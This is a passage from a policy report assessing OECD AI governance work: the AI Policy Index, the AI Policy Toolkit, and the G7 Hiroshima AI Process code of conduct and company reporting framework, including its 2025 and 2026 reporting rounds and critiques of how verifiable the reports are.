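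The resulting composite score makes countries easier to compare but depends partly on the choice of weights and estimates. The OECD publishes country profiles and says the Index is neither a ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation. The Index so far covers only OECD members, which excludes India and Brazil. The OECD also warns against overinterpreting changes from one year to the next, because the indicators may change.

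A larger limitation is that none of the Index's five components is devoted to the values-based principles, so a country could score well even if companies there told people little about the AI systems used to assess them. High investment is also weak evidence that a government followed the Recommendation, since a country with large technology companies would probably attract investment anyway. The Index is more useful for finding a specific weakness, such as a shortage of skills, than for showing whether the AI Principles work.

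### A toolkit for choosing policies

Ministers asked for the AI Policy Toolkit in 2025, and the OECD released a first version under the GPAI name at the ministerial meeting of June 2026. It is meant for officials who accept the AI Principles and want to know how to apply them. In a launch post published by the OECD, a writer from Costa Rica said that agreeing on principles is usually easier than finding examples of how other countries made them work.

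An official starts with a questionnaire in six parts, each taking about 15 to 30 minutes, and different ministries can fill in different parts. Some questions depend on earlier answers, so a country without the specialised chips needed to train AI, for example, is not asked who may use them. The official then receives a list of gaps and possible priorities, without a score, and can look for examples in a database of more than 2,000 policy initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions. The database held 1,020 initiatives in January 2024.

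The search tool runs on OpenAI's models. To limit invented answers, it summarises one document at a time and shows the original beside the summary. In its guide to the OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit*, the Secretariat admits that errors remain possible and that it has too few examples from poorer countries for some topics. This gap is serious because those countries are among the most likely to need help. The toolkit was available only in English at first, and the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* still labels it a beta version.

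The OECD tested the idea at workshops in Thailand, Costa Rica and Kenya. Officials in Bangkok wanted help deciding which measures to take first and co-ordinating ministries, according to the OECD's *From dialogue to delivery*. A list of gaps would meet only part of that need. The OECD presents the toolkit as a record of what governments have done and the Index as a measure of the results, but the two overlap because the Index also covers policies and institutions.

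### Voluntary principles and binding law

Ministers kept the AI Principles voluntary and general when they revised them in 2024, adding new qualifications along with new duties. The next report to the Council is due by 2029, and later reports may be up to ten years apart.

The OECD argues that its approach lets countries with different laws and resources adapt the principles at their own pace. It can also point to how widely governments have used them. By early 2024, 41 of the 46 Adherents had a national AI strategy, up from only a few countries in 2017. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye reported drawing on the AI Principles in theirs. These direct references are better evidence of influence than the number of strategies, which shows little on its own because governments had many other reasons to write a strategy in those years.

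The OECD's clearest contribution to binding law is its definition of an AI system. The OECD describes countries as turning its principles into binding law, but its examples support a narrower claim. The UK and Israel based their national principles on the OECD's, and those principles are not binding either. The EU's AI Act is binding and uses the OECD's definition, but its main features are bans on some uses of AI and checks on high-risk systems before sale, neither of which the Recommendation requires. The definition saves legislators from writing their own and settles what a law covers, but it does not determine what the law requires.

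Two of the OECD's other examples did not last. Canada's proposed AI law, which its government had described as aligned with the AI Principles, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. President Trump revoked the US executive order on safe and trustworthy AI that same month. Both countries remained Adherents, and neither had clearly breached the Recommendation.

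## Company reporting for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process, 2023–2026

The AI Principles apply to companies as well as governments, but the OECD's reviews of the Principles mostly cover what governments have done. Since 2025, companies have been able to report to the OECD on how they apply a code of conduct written by the G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies. The code and the reporting are part of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which G7 leaders launched at their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, Japan, about six months after ChatGPT came out.

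### The code of conduct

G7 leaders welcomed the code on 30 October 2023. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, they call on the developers of the most advanced systems to take 11 actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with the help of outside testers.
2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release.
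3. Publish what systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
6. Invest in security, including for model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work.
7. Develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognise AI-generated content.
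8. Give priority to research that reduces risks.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and use them.
11. Manage the quality of data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The G7 wrote the code to build on the AI Principles, and most of its actions have a counterpart there, but the code is more specific. The AI Principles refer to foreseeable misuse in general, whereas under the code developers should test whether a system could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, find and exploit flaws in software, interfere with critical infrastructure, or copy itself. The OECD added some of the other topics in the code, such as intellectual property and disinformation, to the AI Principles six months later.

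The code is voluntary, and many of its actions are qualified with "as appropriate" or "where technically feasible". The G7 intended it to guide companies while governments worked on "more enduring" rules. The G7 also promised to develop ways to monitor the code, in consultation with the OECD and GPAI.

### From a G7 request to a questionnaire

The G7's technology ministers took up that promise in Trento, Italy, in March 2024. An annex to their declaration, *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, set out plans to develop monitoring tools with the OECD's support, partly to "understand the impact and effectiveness" of the code. This was an ambitious aim for what became a questionnaire, because companies' descriptions of their own practices can't establish whether those practices work.

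The OECD drafted the questions with the G7 and outside experts, then tested them between 9 July and 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024). They included large technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and AI auditing firms. None came from France or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency that year.

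After the pilot, the OECD was to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, cut duplication, build an online form and propose a brand for participants. It launched the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

### How an organisation files a report

To take part, an organisation must first be based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or another Adherent to the OECD Recommendation on AI. A government can therefore open the reporting to its companies by signing up to the AI Principles. The rule excludes companies based in China. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for two US research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, also lists countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process but whose companies are excluded, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United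 Arab Emirates.

The organisation then fills in the questionnaire. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections:

1. Identifying and evaluating risks
2. Managing risks and securing information
3. Publishing information about advanced AI systems
4. Governing the organisation and handling incidents
5. Marking AI-generated content and tracing its origin
6. Research and investment in safety
7. Advancing human and global interests

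Some questions ask for a yes or no with room to explain, and others are open-ended. Each reporting organisation must answer every question, leave out confidential information and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that this takes three to four hours, which is probably too low for a large company whose lawyers and engineers have to agree on the text.

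Under the rules for the pilot, the Secretariat checks that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions and that the links in its report work. The Secretariat may ask for supporting information, which it will not publish, but it does not assess or verify the substance of a report. If a Canadian company falsely reported that independent experts test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, the report could still pass these checks.

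The OECD publishes each report in full on OECD.AI. Organisations that also commit to the code can have their names and logos listed there under the "HAIP Brand". The OECD says this listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, but a customer who sees a logo on an OECD website could easily mistake it for either.

Organisations are supposed to report every year. The OECD may remove an organisation from the HAIP Brand page on any of four grounds:

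- It is not based in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It has gone more than a year without completing the questionnaire.
- It has not answered a request for a further submission in time.
- It gave information it did not believe to be accurate, or acted in a way that does not match its report.

The reports carry some weight because a company that exaggerates could be publicly embarrassed. But the Secretariat does not check the substance of the reports, so a journalist, a regulator or a former employee would probably have to find the exaggeration first.

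### The first round: 20 reports or 25

OECD pages give both 20 and 25 as the number of reports in the first round, because reports kept arriving. In April 2025 the OECD announced the first 19 in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, added the twentieth on 28 May. The OECD analysed these 20 reports that September. Reports from Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA and Infosys followed between October and December, according to the OECD's table of reports, bringing the year's total to 25. On a later page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD writes that the September analysis covered all 25, which can't be right because the last five came after it.

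The first round included reports from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, nine Japanese companies, a Korean preparatory school and three organisations with fewer than ten employees.

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed the 20 reports for the OECD. Many organisations described adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and combined measurements with expert judgement. Developers of the most capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Larger technology firms tended to focus more on society-wide risks.

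Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few apart from some large firms used watermarks or cryptographic signatures to mark AI-generated content, according to the OECD (2025). In *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD notes that companies selling to consumers published documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses mostly gave the information in contracts. Outsiders will therefore find much less information about companies that sell to businesses.

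These findings come from voluntary self-reports by 20 organisations. They probably make the industry look more careful than it is, because a company with few precautions to report has less reason to volunteer.

University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, and many said that bringing departments together to agree on terms and responsibilities was as valuable as the published report, according to an OECD post, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. This benefit would not depend on outsiders checking the answers, though the evidence for it also comes from the participants.

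### Version 2.0

Participants in the first round had asked for clearer guidance, a simpler form and questions suited to their role. Some had been unsure whether to report on particular models or the whole company. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

The OECD tested a new version with organisations from seven countries and launched it on 28 May 2026, at an event alongside the G7 technology ministers' meeting in Paris. Version 2.0 distinguishes between model developers, application developers (who build products on top of models) and deployers (who use AI systems in their own work). Each can focus on the questions relevant to its role, so a transport company that buys a chatbot should have less to explain about how its supplier trained the model. The OECD also added questions about AI agents, and several questions now have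 both tick boxes and space for a description.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version by the launch, according to the OECD (2026). About 20 of them had a new report in the OECD's table on 30 November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI had pledged but did not yet have one. Anthropic reported again without being on the list of pledges, and Google appears to have done the same. The OECD published both companies' reports on 2 October.

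The pledges have no fixed deadline. The OECD first asked organisations that wanted to be in its next analysis to report by 1 September 2026, but by November it was giving the date as 15 January 2027. The annual rule also seems to be applied loosely. By the end of November, nine of the 25 first-round organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, had published nothing new for more than a year, and their old reports were still in the table.

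### Who reported in 2026, and what they wrote about agents

*Inside AI risk management*, a post by three OECD staff members published on 23 November 2026, introduced the 31 reports submitted between June and September. A comparison of the entries in the OECD's table shows that 16 came from organisations that had also reported in 2025. Nine of the other 15 came from French organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP. No French organisation had reported in the first round. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and its government publicised the new version, which probably explains much of the increase. Four more organisations reported in November, bringing the total to 35.

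The OECD gave its first detailed findings on 1 December, in *Governing agentic AI*. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents, for purposes that include customer service, legal research and health care. Their answers were:

| What organisations with agents reported | Number out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 |
| How they deal with agents in managing risks over a system's life | 16 |
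| Risk assessments of the whole system, as well as the model | 8 |

The last row matters most, because an agent's risks depend heavily on what it can reach. The same model can do much more damage by mistake if it can send emails, open the customer database and remember instructions from an earlier conversation than if it only drafts emails for someone to read. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference. The eight organisations also look at an agent's tools, data, memory and connections to other systems. One of them, with fewer than ten employees, asks what each tool "could do without human action", so a company does not need a large safety department to do this.

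The other 18 may assess whole systems without having mentioned it. But the reporting organisations volunteered to describe how they manage risk, and most did not describe the kind of assessment that agents seem to need.

### Can readers rely on the reports?

Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the first-round reports, surveyed 110 people and held interviews. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations wrote that they tested their systems but rarely gave error rates or other results, and often did not make clear whether a practice was in use or only planned. This was partly because many of the questions covered whether an organisation did something but not how.

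The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages. Microsoft's was the longest, while Anthropic's had ten pages and the Korean school's had 14, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. Length is a crude measure, because some of the best-known developers linked to documents they had already published. Those documents can change after the report comes out, and readers then can't tell what the company originally reported.

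Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and one of the study's contributors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. These ties would tend to make the study more lenient, so they do little to weaken its criticism.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, objects to relying on voluntary commitments. It called the first reports a meaningful step, but in a 2025 statement reproduced in its *Hiroshima AI Process*, it urged the G7 to turn the code's principles into enforceable law. Better answers would not resolve this objection, because a company could honestly describe poor safeguards without having to improve them.

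Version 2.0 partly addresses the complaint about comparability. Tick-boxes let readers count how many organisations report a practice, and the division by role lets them compare organisations with the same role. But a ticked box takes less effort than a written paragraph and is no better verified, so the figures on agents only count what organisations claim.

Participating companies have mostly defended the framework on other grounds. Amanda Craig of Microsoft said in the OECD's 2025 press release that it could streamline reporting and help organisations agree on what to disclose. Goldman (2026) argues in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that differing national rules are a main obstacle to responsible AI and that companies need a common framework. She is an executive at Salesforce, which has reported twice and contributed to version 2.0.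 Both companies would save money if one questionnaire satisfied several governments. Their point about cost is reasonable, but it does not address whether the answers are true.

Participants also objected strongly when the Tokyo researchers proposed a way of scoring the reports. They feared that rankings would penalise honest companies and discourage others from taking part. This is a fair concern in a voluntary scheme, where a company that admits a weakness could score below one that hides it. The objection also benefits companies whose practices would compare badly.

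The case for the framework's fit with EU law comes from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation that is not among those reporting. Its comparison, described in *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 touch on requirements in the EU's AI Act or the accompanying code of practice. Of these questions, 58% aligned strongly or partially with the requirements, which is a little under half of all the questions.

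A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can therefore reuse much of it in its Hiroshima report, which makes some of it public. This could also provide an indirect check, because a company would take a risk by telling the public one thing and an EU regulator another. The check would work only for companies that the EU's rules cover, and only on questions that overlap.

Bogen and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy, in which organisations state which parts of a report independent auditors have reviewed, who the auditors were and what they found. The Secretariat would not have to audit anyone, and readers could at least tell which claims auditors had checked.

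### No role for the Forum

The G7 and OECD documents that set up and describe this work give the Global Forum on Technology no role in it. The 2023 code names the OECD and GPAI as partners for monitoring, and the Trento annex adds UNESCO. In the G7 (2026) declaration from Paris, ministers credit the OECD's support for the reporting "through the Global Partnership on AI". GPAI's ministers had made the framework a priority that February. The declaration also mentions a G7 working group on quantum technologies, but not the Forum's work on them.

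The OECD, Japan's communications ministry, Infosys and Microsoft co-hosted a discussion of the reporting framework in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, according to the OECD's page *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. The Global Forum on Technology's task was to look for gaps left by other bodies, but the G7 had already turned to the OECD and GPAI for the Hiroshima work by the time the Forum held its first large events. Karine Perset worked on both projects, co-writing the analysis of the first 20 company reports and reviewing the Forum's papers on quantum and immersive technologies.
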